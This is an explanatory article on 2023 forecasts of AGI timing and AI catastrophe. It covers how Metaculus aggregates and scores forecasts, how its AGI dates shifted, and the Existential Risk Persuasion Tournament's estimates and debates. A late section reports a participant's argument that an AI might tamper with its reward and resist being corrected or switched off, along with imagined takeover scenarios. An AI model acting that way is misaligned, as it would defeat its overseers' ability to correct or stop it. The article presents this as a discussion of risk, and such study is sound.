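# What forecasters and superforecasters said about AGI and AI catastrophe in 2023

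## The 2023 dispute and the two kinds of forecaster

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the broad range of mental work people can. Researchers had argued for decades, mostly among themselves, about when it might arrive and whether it would be safe. The argument became public after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot open to anyone, on 30 November 2022, and then a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. People debating whether these systems showed that AGI was close enough to justify emergency measures often cited two sets of forecasts. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the crowd had moved its AGI dates decades closer. The second set came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose results the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published in July 2023. In that tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting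 tournaments, gave AI catastrophe far lower probabilities than AI experts did.

The best-known call for emergency measures was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter based its request on the claim that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper titled *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. It has gathered 31,810 signatures. On 31 March the institute explained, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that it was not calling for a ban on AI research in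 general or for the withdrawal of products already on the market.

A second appeal, one sentence long, followed on 30 May. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories as including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

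Neither text contains a date for AGI or a probability of disaster. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that people in policy debates assume such risks are big enough to matter, but hardly anyone states the probability they start from. Once somebody writes down a number, others can at least explain why theirs is higher or lower.

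Katja Grace asked AI researchers for forecasts in 2016 and again in 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviewed their answers and doubted their reliability. In 2016 the median respondent expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. When Grace asked instead about automating every occupation, which should mean much the same thing, the median answer was 2138. The 2022 respondents expected AI to reach a certain level of poker in 2027, but a program had already reached it in 2019. Alexander allows that this may have been a trick question. However, ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and, by the judges' count, met five milestones that the respondents had placed between four and ten years away. Knowing how to build AI seemed to be a different skill from predicting it, so Alexander turned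 to people who practise prediction.

### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and forecast. Unlike in a prediction market, users don't buy shares or stake money. They are self-selected and not representative of any wider group, and the site's main subjects include AI and effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk. One of its two founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The letter and the forecasts came from closely related communities, though that is no reason to suspect the forecasts.

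On a yes-or-no question, each user enters a probability. Metaculus combines these into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The *n*th-oldest standing forecast has a weight proportional to e^√n, so among a hundred forecasts the newest counts about nineteen times as much as the fiftieth. The community prediction can therefore move quickly after news.

The community prediction can also move when nobody has changed their forecast. In an example from the site's guide, Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community prediction is the median, 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts. Part of a swing in a chart of AGI dates may therefore come from changes in who is forecasting.

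For a "when" question, each Metaculus user spreads probability over a range of dates, and the site combines these forecasts into one. The median is the date by which the crowd gives the event a 50% chance of happening. The site also marks the 25th and 75th percentiles. Suppose the median were 2040 and those percentiles were 2030 and 2065. The crowd would then see a 25% chance that the event happens before 2030 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2065 or never. A newspaper that reports only "2040" leaves out how uncertain the forecast is.

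Once the outcome is known, the question resolves and users receive points. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the present system, which replaced an older mixture of similar scores in late 2023. Its simplest score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability the user gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores zero. A forecast of 80% gains 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not, while a forecast of 90% gains 85 or loses 232. Users get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes 80% can expect 28 points on average from forecasting 80%, but only about 21 from exaggerating to 90%. But a user who moves an AGI date by ten years may wait decades for the question to resolve and show whether the change was wise.

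Metaculus' crowd does well on questions that have resolved. Its *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that events the site rates at 70% happen roughly 70% of the time. The crowd seems to do less well on AI. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, which measured how far the crowd beat a simple formula based on past frequency. The margin was 1.25 over all questions and 0.88 on those about AI. The AI questions may have been more difficult, and 56 is a small sample.

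### Where superforecasters come from

Superforecasters, unlike Metaculus users in general, have gone through a selection process. The method goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting predictions from political experts in the 1980s and found that specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012.

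At the end of each year the team identified the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and put them to work together. Their scores held up afterwards. If they had merely been lucky, their scores would have fallen back towards the average. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were also more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead. This is strong evidence of skill, better than most pundits or professional experts can offer.

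However, superforecasters had shown their skill on IARPA's questions, which were mainly about geopolitics and usually looked less than a year ahead. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. Many of the probabilities at issue for AI catastrophe are well below 10%, and Karger acknowledges that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

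Good forecasters tend to start with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened, and adjust from there. This works well for coups and elections but is harder to apply to AGI, where the forecast depends mostly on which events count as similar. Skill at adjusting a base rate does little to settle that choice. No past technology has killed a tenth of humanity, so a forecaster who starts from past technologies begins with a probability of catastrophe near zero. A forecaster who starts from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one appeared begins much higher.

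In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) noted that most Good Judgment forecasts covered only the next one to six months, so they are little guide to how well people can forecast ten or more years ahead. Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from old long-range forecasts instead, but found that most were too vague to score or gave no probability. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a program that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else would have counted, and forecasters of AGI have the same problem today.

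Better evidence has since come from some forecasts Tetlock had kept from 1988 and 1997, which looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of the 25-year forecasts fell due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster for borders, where expertise had not helped at short range. So long-range forecasting is not hopeless, and whether to trust the specialist depends on the subject. These results apply only loosely to AI, because the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and have a known history, their samples were small, and the people they scored were not superforecasters.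 No one in 2023, AI expert or superforecaster, had a tested record of forecasting new technology several decades ahead.

### What it takes to score a forecast

The IARPA tournaments used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Mellers and colleagues use the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of 2016. He was, so a forecaster who gave that a 60% chance scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Had he fallen, the score would have been (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% always scores 0.25. (Some authors add the squares for both outcomes, which doubles every score.) The Metaculus community prediction averaged 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021.

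A single score means little, since a foolish forecast can come off. Reputations rest on averages over hundreds of questions.

If one person in late 2022 gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 1% and another gave it 10%, their forecasts can't be scored until the catastrophe happens or the century ends, because the score is calculated from an outcome of 1 or 0. Years without a catastrophe hardly help in judging between them. According to Tetlock and colleagues, an event with a constant yearly chance *f* has a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T* chance of happening at least once in *T* years. A 10% risk spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100 comes to about 0.14% a year, so even the person who gave 10% would have been more than 99% confident that no catastrophe would happen by late 2026. The even spread is unrealistic because most people who fear AI expect the danger to grow as the systems advance, which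 makes the early years even less informative.

Waiting until 2100 would not settle much either. If AI causes human extinction, no one will be able to score the forecasts. If the century passes safely, the two forecasters will score 0.0001 and 0.01, and the outcome will favour the less worried one by odds of only 1.1 to 1.

### When, and how dangerous

People in 2023 often confused the question of when AGI would arrive with the question of how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. The Metaculus dates were forecasts of AGI's arrival, while the XPT figures that drew attention were estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

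The chance that AGI causes a catastrophe this century is the chance that it arrives by 2100 multiplied by the chance that it then causes one. Suppose two people both think AGI is 80% likely by 2100. If one puts the chance that it then causes a catastrophe at 1% and the other at 20%, their totals are 0.8% and 16%, a twentyfold gap even though they agree about timing. Somebody else might expect AGI within ten years and think it nearly harmless. A shift to an earlier Metaculus date for AGI therefore does not prove that the superforecasters were wrong about danger, and a low estimate of danger does not imply that AGI is far off.

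The two questions are related, because an earlier arrival of AGI leaves less time to make the systems safe and more years before 2100 in which something can go wrong. A forecaster who moves their AGI date earlier will therefore usually have some reason to raise their estimate of the risk as well. How much they should raise it depends on what they think AGI would do and whether they expect governments and companies to react in time.

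The timing of the forecasts also makes them harder to compare. Much of the shift toward earlier AGI dates on Metaculus came before ChatGPT's release, and the XPT's participants finished forecasting before they could have used it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The Metaculus crowd's date for a first, weaker form of AGI drops steeply |
| June 2022 | FRI opens the XPT |
| 31 October 2022 | The XPT's forecasts close |
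| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Date of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| July 2023 | FRI publishes the XPT's results |

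## The Metaculus crowd's AGI dates

Metaculus has two main questions on when AGI will arrive. The older and easier one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in January 2020. Its text, which *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, sets four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily:

- It reliably passes a Turing test, in which a machine must convince judges in conversation that it is human, of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots.
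- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where working out what "it" means takes common sense.
- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
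- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system has to do all four, which rules out a bundle of specialist programs. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or name objects while it plays. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

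The harder question concerns the first "general" AI system, without the "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on another forecasting site, lists its criteria:

- It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask the machine.
- Given a suitable robot body and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
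- It averages at least 90% on a large set of multiple-choice exams compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with no subject below 75%.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, counting only its first answer to each.

Both lists of criteria are narrower than most people's idea of AGI. Every task is short, except perhaps assembling the model car, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do an office worker's job for a week. Critics raised this in 2022, and also questioned whether forecasters were using the written criteria or their own idea of AGI.

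### How far the dates fell

The most widely circulated figures in 2023 came from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It gave medians of January 2026 for weak AGI and October 2031 for general AI, compared with October 2042 and mid-2057 about a year earlier. The article must date from spring 2023, because it mentions Microsoft researchers' paper on GPT-4, which came out in late March, and its year-old figure for weak AGI was the median before the date dropped in April 2022.

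For the months in between, a post by Hadshar, written with FRI, gives both medians from when the XPT closed. In *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), a blogger also recorded the forecast date on each visit to Metaculus. The post does not name the question, but its dates fit the weak AGI one. The last three rows of the table come from Metaculus' own pages.

| When the crowd was forecasting | Weak AGI median | General AI median |
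|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| April 2022 | 2036, then early 2032 | |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Mid-2025 | May 2027 | |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Between May and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

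Between early 2022 and spring 2023, the Metaculus crowd's date for weak AGI moved nearly 17 years earlier. About 14 years of that shift had happened by 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. That is roughly 85% of the shift, or 90% if measured from the 2047 peak. The date for general AI moved nearly 26 years earlier, and 17 of those years, about two-thirds, also came before the release. ChatGPT's release made little immediate difference. Nine days later, the weak AGI date was October 2027, at most about a year earlier than at the end of October.

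Counting in years makes the later change look smaller than it was, because a date that is already close can't move much closer. In early 2022 the crowd expected to wait about 35 years for general AI. By the end of October, before ChatGPT's release, the wait had roughly halved to about 18 years, and by the following spring it had roughly halved again to about eight and a half. The expected wait for weak AGI fell from about 20 years to between five and six, and then to under three.

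The median date for weak AGI was 2032 in August 2020. It then rose by 15 years in 14 months, with only a few hundred people forecasting and no obvious setback in AI to explain the change. Much of the sharp fall in 2022 therefore returned the median toward its 2020 level.

### What moved the crowd

The forecasters mostly credited new models. Hadshar quotes XPT teams who were watching Metaculus and attributed its shift to a "string of astounding AI models". They named GPT-3 and LaMDA, language models from OpenAI and Google, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which make pictures from written descriptions. One team highlighted Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. Gato was directly relevant to the requirement for one unified system. Others pointed to PaLM, a very large Google language model, and to DeepMind's Chinchilla, which showed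 that developers could get better results from the same computing power by training smaller models on more text. Most of these models appeared between March and August 2022.

The timing does not fit perfectly. In a comment on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023), the writer Gwern noticed that the general AI date had drifted later throughout 2021 and seemed to turn around in December, before any of the 2022 models came out. Another commenter replied that the data were too noisy to pin the change to a particular month, and suggested that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model is asked to write out its reasoning step by step, had started to attract attention at about that time.

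An influx of new forecasters may also explain the shift in the median. In spring 2022 the number of people forecasting weak AGI rose about 25% in a month, from 284 to 354. About 60 of the newcomers joined within a few days, while alarmed posts about the new models were circulating. People who join a question after reading that AGI is close will tend to give early dates, and Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, which makes this explanation a serious possibility. If none of the existing forecasters had changed their answers, the newest 70 forecasts would have carried about seven-eighths of the total weight, so newcomers could have moved the median almost by themselves.

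It is hard to tell from a chart of medians how much newcomers contributed to the drop. Established forecasters who thought the newcomers were panicking could have forecast again and moved the median back to a later date, but that did not happen. The median was 2029 by June and 2026 a year later, when 747 people had forecast. But the number of forecasters more than doubled in a year, so the two medians came from substantially different groups. Newcomers probably explain some of the speed of the April drop, but they are a less convincing explanation for the whole year's change.

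Forecasts on related questions also seemed inconsistent. In March 2023, the forecast on a separate Metaculus question was 42.6 months from weak AGI to superintelligence, though the two main dates were about eight years apart. A commenter under Chris_Leong's post called this inconsistent, since a superintelligence ought to be able to do whatever a general AI can. Someone else replied that the questions have different criteria. That is a fair point, because a system might be superhuman at intellectual work before anyone has it build a model Ferrari. The first commenter argued that the criteria still implied a gap at least as long as the one between the two main dates. Different people also answer each question, and the median of a gap need not equal the gap between two medians. These explanations don't quite account for a difference of more than four years, which suggests that the general AI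 date was a looser estimate than its month and year implied.

### Extrapolating the fall

Under the same post, a commenter called Gabe M plotted each of the crowd's median dates for general AI against the day the crowd gave it, and fitted a straight line. On that line, the median moved 5.5 years earlier for each year that passed, and would match the current date on 9 October 2025. In the forecasts from 2022 onwards alone, it moved 16 years earlier per year. The remaining wait was about ten years and shrinking by 17 years annually (16 from revisions and one from the passage of time), so at that rate general AI would arrive in about seven months, on 31 October 2023.

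The same data produced two answers two years apart, which is a reason to be cautious about the method. A third commenter observed that the choice of model can determine the conclusion in advance. The points could equally show one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a fairly flat, noisy stretch, and a line fitted to that stretch would not have reached the current date any time soon.

A deeper objection is that forecasters who know which way they will change their minds should do so now. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and thinks there is a one in four chance of impressive news this year that would raise this to 50%. To be consistent, they must lower it to 10% if the year passes without such news, since a quarter of 50 plus three-quarters of 10 is 20. Good news can still surprise them, but the average change they expect should be zero. This rule applies to probabilities.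 A median date can drift a little, though in a year without news it should drift later, because AGI has failed to arrive.

A long run of revisions in one direction suggests either a series of surprises or a crowd that reacts too slowly. Some people at the time told forecasters to "update all the way", meaning that anyone who had understood GPT-3 in 2020 should already have expected GPT-4. An anonymous commenter replied that, to outsiders, excited reports about AI had sounded much like excited reports about cryptocurrency until they could try the systems. Both may be right about different forecasters. In either case, the existing trend is no reason to expect the next revision to go the same way.

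That had not happened by 31 October 2023 or by 9 October 2025. At the end of October 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI was June 2033, more than a year and a half later than the median in spring 2023.

### The crowd's record on AI

In May 2023 Metaculus staff reviewed the site's record on AI questions that had resolved, partly to answer a claim that its performance was "near chance". On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. For 88 questions with a number or date as the answer, the staff used a score that treats a forecast as a yes-or-no prediction at every possible threshold and averages the results. The community prediction scored 0.096 on these, better than the 0.172 that comes from spreading probability evenly over the range.

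The crowd's score of 0.207 on AI questions suggests it knew something, but was much worse than its average of 0.108 on all questions that resolved in 2021. The reviewers suspected that AI questions are harder, and calculated that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have done worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The crowd could therefore reasonably have been well calibrated, but that alone wouldn't make its dates useful, since a calibrated forecaster with little information also scores close to 0.25. One of the reviewers added that the crowd had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions it got most wrong.

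Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned Metaculus forecasts of AI progress in 2019. An outside review, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), found that their average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved numerical questions (higher is better).

This kind of record also does not carry over easily to AGI. The resolved questions covered topics such as laboratory funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields, and the reviewers warned that good overall performance did not guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular AI question.

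### AI researchers moved later

AI researchers' dates also moved closer, but with different timing. In the surveys that Alexander had criticised, the median date for machines outdoing human workers at every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2059. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put mostly the same questions to 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and found a median of 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still uses that figure in its review of the field. The median moved 12 years earlier in 14 months, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

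Some of the change could come from who answered. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, recruited about 700 people from two publication venues in 2022, and in 2023 it recruited from six. The wording of the questions also still made a large difference, and the expected dates moved earlier by one to five decades depending on the question. But they moved earlier on every question, and few of the respondents can have been among the newcomers who joined Metaculus in April 2022. This makes it harder to dismiss the Metaculus crowd's shift as the excitement of one online community.

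The crowd changed its dates before the researchers changed theirs. Later events suggest this was foresight rather than overreaction, at least about the direction. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

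### After January 2026

January 2026 passed without the weak AGI question resolving, but the crowd had abandoned that date long before. In mid-2025 Metaculus showed a median of 2 May 2027, with half the probability falling between December 2025 and May 2030. The most recent listing, which dates from between mid-May and late October 2026, has both questions still open. It gives 3 September 2027 for weak AGI, with half the probability between September 2026 and November 2029, and 8 November 2030 for general AI, with half between March 2028 and October 2036. In more than three years, the weak AGI date has moved 20 months later, while the general AI date has moved about a year earlier. The gap between them is now 38 months, still longer than the 28 months the crowd estimates between weak AGI and superintelligence, so the old inconsistency is smaller but remains.

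Weak AGI did not arrive by January 2026, the crowd's median date in spring 2023. That miss is not much of a failure in itself, because the crowd had given a 50% chance that weak AGI would come later.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as met, according to Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*: Winograd schemas by GPT-3, the SAT by GPT-4 and the Turing test by GPT-4.5. That left only the Atari game. The criteria require a single model, and Mollick's list names three, though a newer model could presumably pass all three tests. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is difficult to check for a system trained on much of the web.

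Whether AI has met the Turing test criterion is more doubtful. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that judges in a March 2025 experiment took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, written in 2023, argues that this was always the hardest of the four criteria because the judges try to identify the machine. In the contest's finals, each of four judges questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes, and the program had to fool half of them. Nobody can now win the medal, since the organisers last held the contest in 2019. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous".

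Specialist programs beat *Montezuma's Revenge* years ago, with the help of hand-written rules and saved game positions. To settle the Metaculus question, a general system would have to learn the game in under 100 hours of play, and a company with a leading model has little commercial reason to try.

Some people think AGI has already arrived. Johnson describes four scholars at UC San Diego who argue that current language models are AGI by any reasonable standard. In September 2026, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang agreed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man said what definition he was using.

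Much of the crowd's error on weak AGI therefore seems to come from the tests chosen in 2020, when a video game looked like a natural measure of general intelligence and a chatbot contest was still recent. The crowd is still partly responsible, because forecasters could read the criteria and their task was to predict when someone would meet them and take the trouble to show it. The general AI question may have the same problem with its model Ferrari test, which depends on progress in robotics as well as in language models.

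## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock began planning the XPT in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which includes a table of personal estimates of the risks facing humanity, and people cited the table widely because there was little else to cite. Karger and Tetlock wanted estimates from a large group of people who were all answering the same carefully defined questions. The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (FRI's forum posts give these numbers the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions.)

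Karger described the recruitment in Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), the interview quoted earlier. FRI wrote to academic laboratories, companies, think tanks and its own contacts, and about 500 people applied. Analysts then used applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert and in which field. About 30 of the experts who forecast AI risk were AI specialists. The others mostly worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

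The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, discussed the questions on an online platform and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read what other teams had forecast and could revise once more. Throughout the tournament, participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

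### Paying for forecasts nobody can check

FRI set money aside to reward accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Such rewards would not work for questions about 2100, since few people will try harder now for a bonus due in 78 years. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended reciprocal scoring for questions like these. Participants give their own forecast and also earn money for accurately predicting what the superforecasters and the experts will say.

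Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, but expects the superforecasters to say 0.5% and the experts 4%. The payment depends on how close 0.5% and 4% are to the groups' actual answers. The participant's own 5% doesn't affect the payment, so the participant has no financial reason to move it towards the consensus.

The method assumes that a well-informed group's answer will be close to the truth, so predicting it requires thinking hard about the question itself. It would fail with a badly chosen group. For example, someone predicting what a random New Yorker would say about a complicated subject might do best by guessing 50%. Karger described a test in which 500 members of the public forecast without any incentive, 500 earned money for accuracy, and 500 earned money for matching superforecasters whose answers they couldn't see. The two paid groups were about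 equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group.

But that test used short-run questions, on which superforecasters are known to be good, so it can't show that their views on AI in 2100 are worth predicting. Also, the XPT's headline figures are the participants' own forecasts, which earned them nothing on the long-run questions.

### The risk estimates

Hadshar reports the final medians. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any case in which AI reduces the population below 5,000.

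| Outcome | Forecasters | Number | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between five and six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction is about eight times as high. Whether the ratio or the difference matters more depends on the purpose. In a cost-benefit calculation, making extinction eight times as likely makes the expected damage from it eight times as large. A government that wanted to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5% would need to act if it accepted the experts' figure, but not if it accepted the superforecasters'.

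The two groups disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. The results are fairly close, at about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts.

The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, higher than their figure for AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Their AI figures were lower than those on Metaculus, where the crowd gave a 3.99% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

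### Forecasts of AGI

Forecasters in the XPT predicted when "advanced AI" would arrive. The criteria were close to those of Metaculus' general AI question, with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model Ferrari. The superforecasters' median was 2060 (90% range 2035 to 2120), and the AI experts' was 2046 (2029 to 2100). On the day the tournament closed, the median for Metaculus' general AI question was 2040, even though its criteria were harder to meet. One XPT team noticed the discrepancy, but thought the Metaculus crowd was underestimating how difficult it would be for one system to do everything.

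Participants also forecast whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for early warnings about superintelligent machines, would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%. Only five AI experts answered this question, and nine answered the one about advanced AI, so their medians could easily have been different with other respondents.

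The definition of AGI made a large difference. In a survey after the tournament, FRI defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or that transformed the world to a comparable degree. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070. In the tournament, they had given a higher probability to Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists, and thought advanced AI as likely as not to arrive by 2060. The survey had more respondents and no incentives, which may explain some of the difference. But the answers are also compatible, because a system could pass the four tests for advanced AI, and convince Bostrom that it is AGI, long before it could replace most workers. A quoted "AGI date" from the superforecasters is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with a definition.

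Participants in the same survey were also asked how likely human extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Among superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% in the tournament to 1% on this assumption. Among AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. Since the superforecasters' figure was still only a sixth of the experts', the two groups disagreed about what AGI would do as well as when it would come.

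The rise may be smaller than it looks, because the survey question did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1% in the main tournament. Anyone who read the question literally could have answered 1% without thinking AGI added much risk.

### What the two sides argued

Some arguments were about how far existing methods could go. Sceptics expected that AGI would need breakthroughs beyond larger models and more computing power, and pointed out that people had been predicting it too early for decades. Their opponents replied that progress had lately been faster than expected. They pointed out that GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it, and argued that further scaling might bring further abilities.

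The sceptics' most common argument against extinction was that killing almost everyone would be extremely difficult. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes that don't depend on the rest of civilisation. The sceptics argued that an AI fighting for control would have little reason to hunt these people down, and that armed forces would resist while it was still trying to secure factories, mines and chips.

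The argument from remote populations is a good one if an AI sets out to kill people one by one, but it is weaker if the AI makes the planet uninhabitable for some other reason. One team imagined a system that lowered atmospheric oxygen to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined one that cooled the Earth to suit its computers. The argument also does little to explain the disagreement over catastrophe, which requires the death of only a tenth of humanity. The worried participants suggested engineered pathogens, nuclear war and attacks on supply chains as ways that could happen.

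One team's AI expert argued that a system trained to maximise a reward might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to do the task. People who noticed would want to correct it or switch it off, and a sufficiently capable system would foresee this and try to stop them. Sceptics answered that AI would have no ill will and might look for resources in space, but the expert's argument doesn't require ill will. A stronger reply was that people would see the danger and refuse to give AI control of critical systems. The worried side expected people to hand over control anyway because it would be so efficient, and thought one careless developer could be enough.

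Karger considers economic growth one of the strongest disagreements outside the risk questions. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, compared with under 3% for superforecasters. The gap would fit a dispute about how fast AI can change the world. However, the 25% seems to come from very few people. It is the median of five AI experts among those who later answered the survey. When 23 AI experts answered the same question there, their median was 5%, compared with 3% for superforecasters.

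### Four months without agreement

Before any discussion, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doubts that even this change shows persuasion. The news may have influenced people, and many experts had left before the end. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) noted dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

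Karger saw some excellent debates and others that resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one type of exchange, an expert would cite Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would reply that these were only one philosopher's opinion, and the argument would go no further.

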